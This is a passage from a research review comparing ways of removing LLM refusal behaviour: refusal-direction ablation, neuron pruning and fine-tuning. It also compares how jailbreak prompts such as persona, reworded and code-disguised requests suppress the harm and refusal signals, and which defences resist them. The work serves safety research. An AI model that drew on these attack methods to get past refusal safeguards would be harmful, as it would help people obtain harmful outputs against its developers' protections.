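The method used to find the refusal direction is a bigger concern. The paper describes subtracting the average activation of the harmful prompts from each harmful prompt's activations, doing the same for the harmless prompts, and taking the direction in which the combined data varies most. But the refusal direction is normally computed as the difference between the two averages, which this subtraction removes. The remaining variation is within each group, and its main direction might reflect topic or length and have little to do with refusal.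 If the code matches the description, a model could keep refusing because the edit missed the refusal direction.

That might explain the most surprising result from Agnihotri and colleagues, that Qwen3 14B lost no refusals. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko got a harmfulness score of 0.70 after removing the direction from the smaller Qwen3-4B. Agnihotri's team did see large losses in Llama 3.3 and some SmolLM2 versions, so their edit does work on some models. Someone should repeat the comparison with the usual difference of averages before a developer chooses pretraining data based on the results.

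### Hiding the direction

Truong tries to hide the refusal direction without retraining the model. The method edits the matrices that write to the residual stream to replace the refusal signal with small random vectors. It then adjusts the later matrices that read from the stream so that the model still refuses as before. An attacker who compares average activations should get a less useful direction.

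Truong measures the effect with a refusal score, where higher values mean a stronger tendency to refuse. In Llama 3 8B, direction removal lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without the defence and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it, so the attack still partly worked. The defence also reduced Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 56% to 34%. Truong tested only this one attack and acknowledges that a more sophisticated search might find the hidden signal. Switching off neurons might also get around the defence, since it doesn't require finding a direction.

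How well Circuit Breakers seems to protect a model against direction removal depends on the measure. In Truong's results, the refusal score of Llama 3 8B after direction removal was 5.5 with Circuit Breakers and 5.7 with no defence, which suggests no protection. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured the harmfulness of the same model's responses under this kind of attack, and found that Circuit Breakers reduced it from 0.75 to 0.24. Both results could be right, because a model trained to disrupt harmful content can stop refusing and still give an answer of little use.

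### Fine-tuning is the main gap

An attacker who fine-tunes a model can change all of its weights and doesn't have to know which parts of it produce refusals. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude this attack from their threat model. Li and colleagues don't test it, and they state that DRAA offers no formal guarantee against arbitrary changes to the weights or unlimited pruning. The good results for both defences therefore come from tests that leave out fine-tuning, one of the most obvious methods of attack.

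There is little reason to expect spreading refusal over more neurons to stop fine-tuning from removing it. It might slow an attacker down, because training would have to weaken more of the network, but neither defence penalises a model for being easy to retrain. In an earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, freezing the most safety-critical weights hardly reduced the success of fine-tuning, apparently because it could bypass them by changing other weights.

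*NLSR*, by Yi, Zheng and colleagues, presents a neuron-level defence against a different fine-tuning threat, in which customers of a hosted service fine-tune a model on malicious data. The defence is meant to restore the model's safety afterwards. A provider can apply this repair because it still controls the model, but someone running a downloaded copy has no reason to do so. Success in the hosted setting therefore wouldn't show that an open model is safe.

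Two other defences, RepNoise and TAR, are better suited to open models, though neither works by locating safety neurons. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* describes RepNoise as adding noise to a model's representations so that harmful fine-tuning has less information to recover, and TAR as training safeguards that are meant to persist when an attacker fine-tunes the released weights.

Testing DRAA in the same way would be fairly simple. A researcher could fine-tune the original model, a version with ordinary safety training, and the DRAA version on the same small set of harmful examples, and measure how quickly each stops refusing. The test should also include harmless training data, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safety. If the DRAA version stopped refusing as quickly as the others, its resistance to neuron ablation would matter only against attackers who do not fine-tune.

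## Do jailbreak prompts cause the same failures?

Ordinary users of a hosted model can't switch off its neurons (ablation), but they can reword a request until the model answers it. These jailbreak prompts could still cause failures similar to those from ablation if they weaken the same internal signal that ablation removes.

### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

A model might answer a disguised request because it no longer recognises the harm, or because it recognises the harm and complies anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified a harmfulness direction in models' activations that differs from the refusal direction. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without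 changing the model's judgement of harm. Some jailbreak methods weakened the refusal signal without much weakening the model's judgement that the request was harmful, so their effect resembles removing the refusal direction.

Other jailbreaks seem to work differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B after the model read a prompt but before it began to answer. All three jailbreaks in this table succeeded.

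| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive |
| Request to a fictional persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Request reworded by another model | Suppressed | Active |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona prompt matches ablation most closely, because the model still represents the harm but loses the refusal signal. The reworded request's success is harder to explain. Chua and colleagues conclude that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but here the model complied even though the direction was active. The signal may have been too weak, or something else may have determined the response. Either way, deleting the refusal direction poorly simulates an attack that leaves it active.

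*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) also suggests that jailbreaks can make a request seem less harmful to the model. In most of the models tested, successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the request. To check that the direction used to measure this signal represented harmfulness, the researchers added it to the model's activations on harmless questions and got refusals. But Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction passes the same test, so the test doesn't show whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal.

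Reading harm from the end of a request also has a more basic problem, because the signal can depend mostly on which token comes last. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) computed a harm direction this way for small models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 runs, the last token explained 97–99% of the variation in the harm signal, probably because 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

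A jailbreak often changes how a prompt ends, so it could lower such a harm signal without making the model any worse at recognising harm. This problem may not affect the larger models in the other studies, which used different prompts, but those models would need the same check before their harm signals could be treated as measures of how well the models recognise harm.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found a related problem with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The probes perfectly separated 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls in all nine models tested. But in the models Frank checked further, probes also perfectly separated food from technology, and in one model they fitted randomly shuffled labels. With thousands of activations and only 48 examples, a classifier can separate almost any two groups. Accuracy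 on examples left out of training was more informative, at about 50% for shuffled labels and 73–100% for real labels.

### Harm recognition during the answer

Even if a prompt hides the harm at first, the model may detect it while writing the answer. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each response and found that the harm signal had returned. It was strong for the persona and reworded prompts and weaker for the prompt disguised as code.

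The refusal signal had also returned for the persona and reworded prompts, which is odd. Chua and colleagues computed this second refusal direction by subtracting the average activations of harmful responses from those of refusals, so the signal should be weak in a response that complies. They suggest the signal arrives too late to change the answer, but the direction may also reflect something other than a tendency to refuse.

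*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports a similar result for prefilling, an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's answer. A monitor that read the harm signal inside Qwen2.5-1.5B flagged every harmful prompt under attack and no harmless ones. But strengthening the signal didn't restore normal refusal, so a signal that detects harm well can still be poor for controlling refusal. At the best settings, the model refused 71–83% of harmful prompts but also 40–50% of harmless ones.

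This matters for mined failures because the neurons that Li and colleagues switch off could support the recognition of harm, the refusal, or both. They could measure both signals in the ablated model and compare the results with the table above to see which jailbreak the ablation most resembles.

### How much depends on the refusal signal?

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) argues that ablation can stand in for jailbreak prompts. It finds that a model's activations align much less with the refusal direction on jailbreak prompts than on plain harmful ones. It therefore proposes removing the direction during training to simulate a worst-case jailbreak. This approach, often called refusal feature adversarial training, teaches the model to refuse even without that direction, and it doesn't require collecting jailbreak prompts.

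*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that safety-neuron activity helps predict which jailbreak prompts will succeed. This doesn't show that the neurons cause the failure, because a prompt could lower their activity but succeed for some other reason.

Chang and colleagues provide better causal evidence because they changed the refusal signal directly. They added or subtracted multiples of the refusal direction in one layer of a one-billion-parameter model while it responded to jailbreak prompts. The model failed to refuse 48% of the time when the signal was unchanged, 74% when it was lowered by two standard deviations, and 21% when it was raised by the same amount.

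They then tested whether the signal explains why two models fail on different prompts. For each prompt, they set the signal in model $M$ to the relative strength it had in model $O$, which had the same design and training data but came from a separate pretraining run. If the signal fully explained the difference, the edited model $M'$ should fail on the same prompts as $O$. They measured how much of the difference the edit removed:

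$$\text{closure}=\frac{r(M',O)-r(M,O)}{r(M,M_{\text{twin}})-r(M,O)}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between two models' failure rates across prompts, and $M_{\text{twin}}$ is a copy of $M$ given the same safety training with the examples in a different order. Suppose $M$ and $O$ correlate at 0.82 before the edit and 0.90 after it, while $M$ and its twin correlate at 0.984. The closure is then 0.08 / 0.164, or about 49%.

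The average over 12 pairs was also 49%. When Chang and colleagues assigned the same values to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike, so the match between values and prompts matters. In this family of small models, one number per prompt accounts for about half of the difference in which jailbreaks work. This supports part of the case for simulating jailbreaks by ablation, but the other half of the difference doesn't depend on that number.

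### Which requests fail?

Jailbreak prompts usually work on some requests and not others. To study how stable this pattern is, Chang and colleagues pretrained three models separately on each of 25 datasets. They then gave each of the 75 models the same safety training in two separate runs, producing 150 models. They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared the models' failure rates on each prompt, after correcting for sampling noise.

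| What two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Prompts that nearly always work on one and also on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Nearly always" here means at least nine times in ten. Changing the pretraining run has a large effect on which jailbreaks work, and changing the data as well adds little. The ranking of attacks is even less stable. Chang and colleagues compared 91 templates, reusable texts that a user can wrap around any request. The best template for one model was also the best for a model from another pretraining run on the same data in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% for a second copy from the same run.

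The models still have many weaknesses in common. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another training run on the same data. So a jailbreak found on one model is worth trying on another, but a developer can't assume it will work.

Removing the refusal direction is much less selective. Chang and colleagues removed each model's own direction in 12 models. The table shows the average share of responses that their automated judge did not label as refusals.

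| Prompts | Intact models | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 26% | 94% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 49% | 96% |

Removing a random direction instead changed the failure rate on plain requests by at most 2.5 percentage points in the three models tested this way. Removing the real direction made all 12 models fail on at least 80% of plain requests, even though the intact models differed in which jailbreaks worked on them. Ablation therefore hides much of the variation that determines which jailbreaks work on a given model. It also makes the overlap between ablation failures and successful jailbreaks uninformative, as it did for the white-box attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, because an ablated model fails on nearly all the requests in any set of successful jailbreaks.

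These percentages overstate how often the models helped. In an audit of jailbreak responses from the 150 intact models, the judge missed few failures but produced many false alarms. It counted 55% of responses as non-refusals, while two human readers, after resolving their disagreements, counted 30%. Correcting for false alarms lowered the average failure rate on jailbreak prompts from 53% to 28% but barely changed the correlations. The audit didn't cover ablated models, so the 94% and 96% are uncorrected.

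### Why full ablation loses the pattern

A toy model shows how ablation and jailbreak prompts could act on the same signal and still break different requests. Suppose that a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is at least 2, and that two harmful requests produce these signals:

| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 6 |
| Addressed to a persona | 1 | 5 |
| Disguised as code | 2.5 | 1 |
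| Refusal direction removed | 0 | 0 |
| Signal lowered by 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The persona works only for request A and the code disguise only for request B. Removing the direction breaks the model's refusal of both, so it doesn't show which jailbreak will work on which request. Lowering the signal by 1.5 is more selective and breaks the refusal only for A, the request closer to the threshold. It doesn't reveal the failure on B, because the plain version of B has a strong signal that the code disguise removes.

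Results from Chang and colleagues suggest that the pairing of template and request matters in practice. For one set of 1,212 jailbreak prompts, they subtracted the average strength of each template and the average difficulty of each request, leaving the effect of combining a particular template with a particular request. Copies from the same run correlated more strongly than models from different runs, and the subtraction widened this gap from 0.21 to 0.53. Models from different runs therefore differ most in which templates work with which requests.

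A developer who wants mined failures to resemble jailbreaks could lower the safety signal about as much as real jailbreak prompts typically do, instead of deleting it. Chang and colleagues found that shifts of half a standard deviation changed how often a model failed but left the ranking of jailbreak prompts almost unchanged. Small shifts might therefore reveal plain requests that the model barely refuses. They would yield fewer failures per request than full ablation and would still miss cases like request B.

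### Can tampering predict jailbreaks?

Ablation might show which models are vulnerable, even if it can't show which prompts will work. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this idea with six attacks on weights or activations and five prompt attacks. They compare tampering to a load test, which puts more stress on a structure than its builders expect.

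Their main experiment used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. They measured how well each attack recovered the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on the subject. Pruning, disturbing the model's activations and fine-tuning on harmless text all tended to work better on the versions that were more vulnerable to prompts. They also fine-tuned each version on biology papers in two ways. The better of the two recovered at least as much of the ability as the best prompt attack did on 64 of the 65 versions.

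Che and colleagues also used attacks that the UK AI Security Institute developed and that most of the team couldn't see. The correlations were weaker, but pruning and harmless fine-tuning still had some predictive value. The stronger fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the institute's attacks on 60 of the 65 versions.

These results support tampering in general more than switching off safety neurons in particular. Che and colleagues pruned with Wanda, which doesn't select neurons for their role in refusal. Recovering suppressed knowledge also differs from getting a model to stop refusing. And the 65 versions aren't independent tests, because 64 of them came from eight unlearning methods, with eight checkpoints saved during each training run.

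The evidence on refusal is more limited. Che and colleagues tested nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of their own prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of Cascade, a private attack carried out over several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning again tended to be more effective than prompts.

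So there is more evidence for using fine-tuning than neuron ablation to get a cautious estimate of how badly unknown prompts could affect a model. But even a good estimate of a model's overall vulnerability wouldn't identify the prompts that break it. In the models of Chang and colleagues, the pretraining data accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed but had little influence on which prompts worked.

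### Does protection carry over to prompts?

Training against ablation could protect a model from jailbreak prompts even if ablation and jailbreak prompts cause different failures. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested Addition by Subtraction, which removes safety neurons during training and then restores them, on ten kinds of reworded request from the SORRY-Bench collection. The training data included no jailbreak prompts. They tested the models with every neuron on, using 440 prompts of each kind. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled, on average and for the "misrepresentation" prompts alone.

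| Model | Average of ten attacks, before → after | Misrepresentation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% → 13% | 73% → 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% → 18% | 55% → 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53% → 33% | 83% → 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% → 27% | 93% → 58% |

This is the best evidence that training against ablation also helps with jailbreak prompts. Over-refusal doesn't explain the improvement, since the trained models refused at most 4% of harmless test prompts. The model that improved least against jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B, also improved least against TwinBreak, the neuron-pruning attack that uses the same scores as the training.

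However, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko don't report how a model trained with DPO alone performs against these prompts. DPO alone produced about 40% of the improvement against TwinBreak in Gemma 2 2B, and it could account for a similar or larger share here. Some kinds of prompt also succeeded more often than the average. Qwen3-4B still fulfilled about half of the requests that used persuasion or claimed an authority's backing.

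Their comparison with older defences shows that resistance to jailbreak prompts does not always match resistance to neuron pruning. The prompt column below gives the share of requests fulfilled, and the NeuroStrike column gives the average harmfulness score.

| Model and defence | Ten prompt attacks | NeuroStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 48% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 16% | 0.79 |
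| Llama 3 8B, DeepRefusal | 22% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B, Addition by Subtraction | 18% | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B, no defence | 42% | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B, W-DOOR | 35% | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Addition by Subtraction | 13% | 0.05 |

Circuit Breakers protected Llama against jailbreak prompts slightly better than Addition by Subtraction did, but hardly reduced the damage from NeuroStrike. W-DOOR had the opposite weakness in Gemma, cutting the NeuroStrike score by 62% but the success of jailbreak prompts by only 15%. A developer therefore can't infer a model's resistance to one kind of attack from its resistance to the other.

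The contrast also depends on the pruning attack. Circuit Breakers gave good protection against TwinBreak, while W-DOOR gave very little, with a score of 0.62.

DeepRefusal, a form of refusal feature adversarial training, did well in both columns, which fits the argument in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. But it also refuses many harmless requests, so it would refuse many jailbreak prompts whether or not the training simulated them accurately.

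### Training the two signals together

HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues propose, tries to prevent jailbreaks from separating recognition of harm from refusal. On a harmful request, it minimises

$$L_h=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how closely the activations align with the two directions, and $m$ is the minimum alignment that training aims for. Suppose that $m=0.3$ and a persona prompt gives $p_{\text{harm}}=0.4$ and $p_{\text{ref}}=0.05$. The first term is then 0 and the second is 0.25, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. On harmless requests, a similar loss pushes both signals down.

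Chua and colleagues describe this as coupling the signals, but the formula has no term that makes one depend on the other. Any link must come from training both on the same requests. Chua and colleagues also apply a similar loss to the first 32 tokens of the response, because some jailbreaks hide the harm until the answer begins.

HARC reduced the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks to less than a quarter of its original level in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without needing failures from a model with its neurons switched off. Chua and colleagues limit their threat model to prompts, so this result doesn't show how HARC models respond to ablation.

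### What is known about DRAA

Li and colleagues do not report testing DRAA on text jailbreak prompts. The nearest evidence is that DRAA made the intact LLaVA-1.5-7B much safer against harmful instructions written in images, while ordinary safety training barely helped.

This shows that DRAA can protect an intact model from at least one attack that changes only the input. But testing this attack isn't a good substitute for testing text jailbreaks, because an instruction written in an image is still a plain request once the model has read it, whereas a persona or a false justification changes the request itself.

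Li and colleagues could easily test this by running the ten SORRY-Bench attacks on the original model, a version with ordinary safety training, SafeNeuron and DRAA. If DRAA did no better than ordinary safety training, its mined failures would mainly help defend against people who edit the weights.

### Mined failures or discovered jailbreaks?

The obvious alternative to mining is to train on jailbreaks that people or automated searches have already found. WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset, contains many harmful requests disguised in various ways, along with harmless requests that look similar.

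Mining failures takes few requests when ablation works well. In Qwen2.5-7B, it should take about 1.2 requests per failure. Reusing known jailbreaks can also be efficient. The ten SORRY-Bench attacks succeeded 42–69% of the time on the four original models, so a developer would need only about two attempts per failure. Most of the effort goes into finding new jailbreaks, especially for a model that already refuses the known ones.

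Discovered jailbreaks are more varied than the mined pairs in DRAA, which all start from plain requests and break the model in the same way. Training on those pairs therefore doesn't teach the model to recognise a harmful request in disguise. Models trained on varied data can still fail, though. Chang and colleagues included WildJailbreak in their models' safety training and removed test prompts that overlapped with the training data. The models still failed on about 28% of jailbreak prompts after the correction for false alarms. Larger models might generalise better.

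The main advantage of a discovered jailbreak is that the deployed model itself gives the unsafe response, whereas in a mined pair only the ablated model does. A developer can pair that response with the model's refusal of the plain version of the same request. Jailbreaks found on another model need retesting because they may not work on the developer's model.

In Chae and colleagues' experiment with Alpaca, responses from a model without its refusal direction still did better than responses to jailbreak prompts. But the jailbreak responses were often theatrical, so the result may reflect the quality of the responses more than how realistic the failures were.

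### Using mined responses as partial answers

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), who introduced W-DOOR in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, describe a way to bring mined failures closer to errors a deployed model could make. They pair refusals from an aligned model with harmful responses from a copy fine-tuned to comply, then check the pairs by hand. This is much like mining in DRAA, except that they break the model by fine-tuning instead of by ablation.

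They don't use the harmful response only as the worse half of a pair. They also place its first few tokens after the request and train the model to refuse from there:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y^s\mid x\oplus y^h_{<k})\big]$$

Here $y^s$ is the refusal, $y^h_{<k}$ is the opening of the harmful response, a random $k$ sets its length, and $\oplus$ joins the two texts. If the request is for fake product reviews, training might give the model the first ten words of a review and teach it to stop and refuse. This trains the model on a situation that a jailbreak could produce without any change to its weights.

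The idea also fits the finding that models often recognise harm once they have begun to answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues report large improvements, especially against prefilling and attacks that append a string of text to a prompt. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's test suggests that the protection is fairly narrow, since W-DOOR lowered the success rate of reworded requests only from 42% to 35%.

DRAA already produces harmful responses that could serve as such openings. A fair trial would train copies of the same model separately on equal numbers of mined pairs, mined openings and discovered jailbreaks, with the same refusals, and test them on kinds of jailbreak that appear in none of the training data. It should include models from several pretraining runs, because a method may look best on one model due to which jailbreaks happen to work on models from that run.
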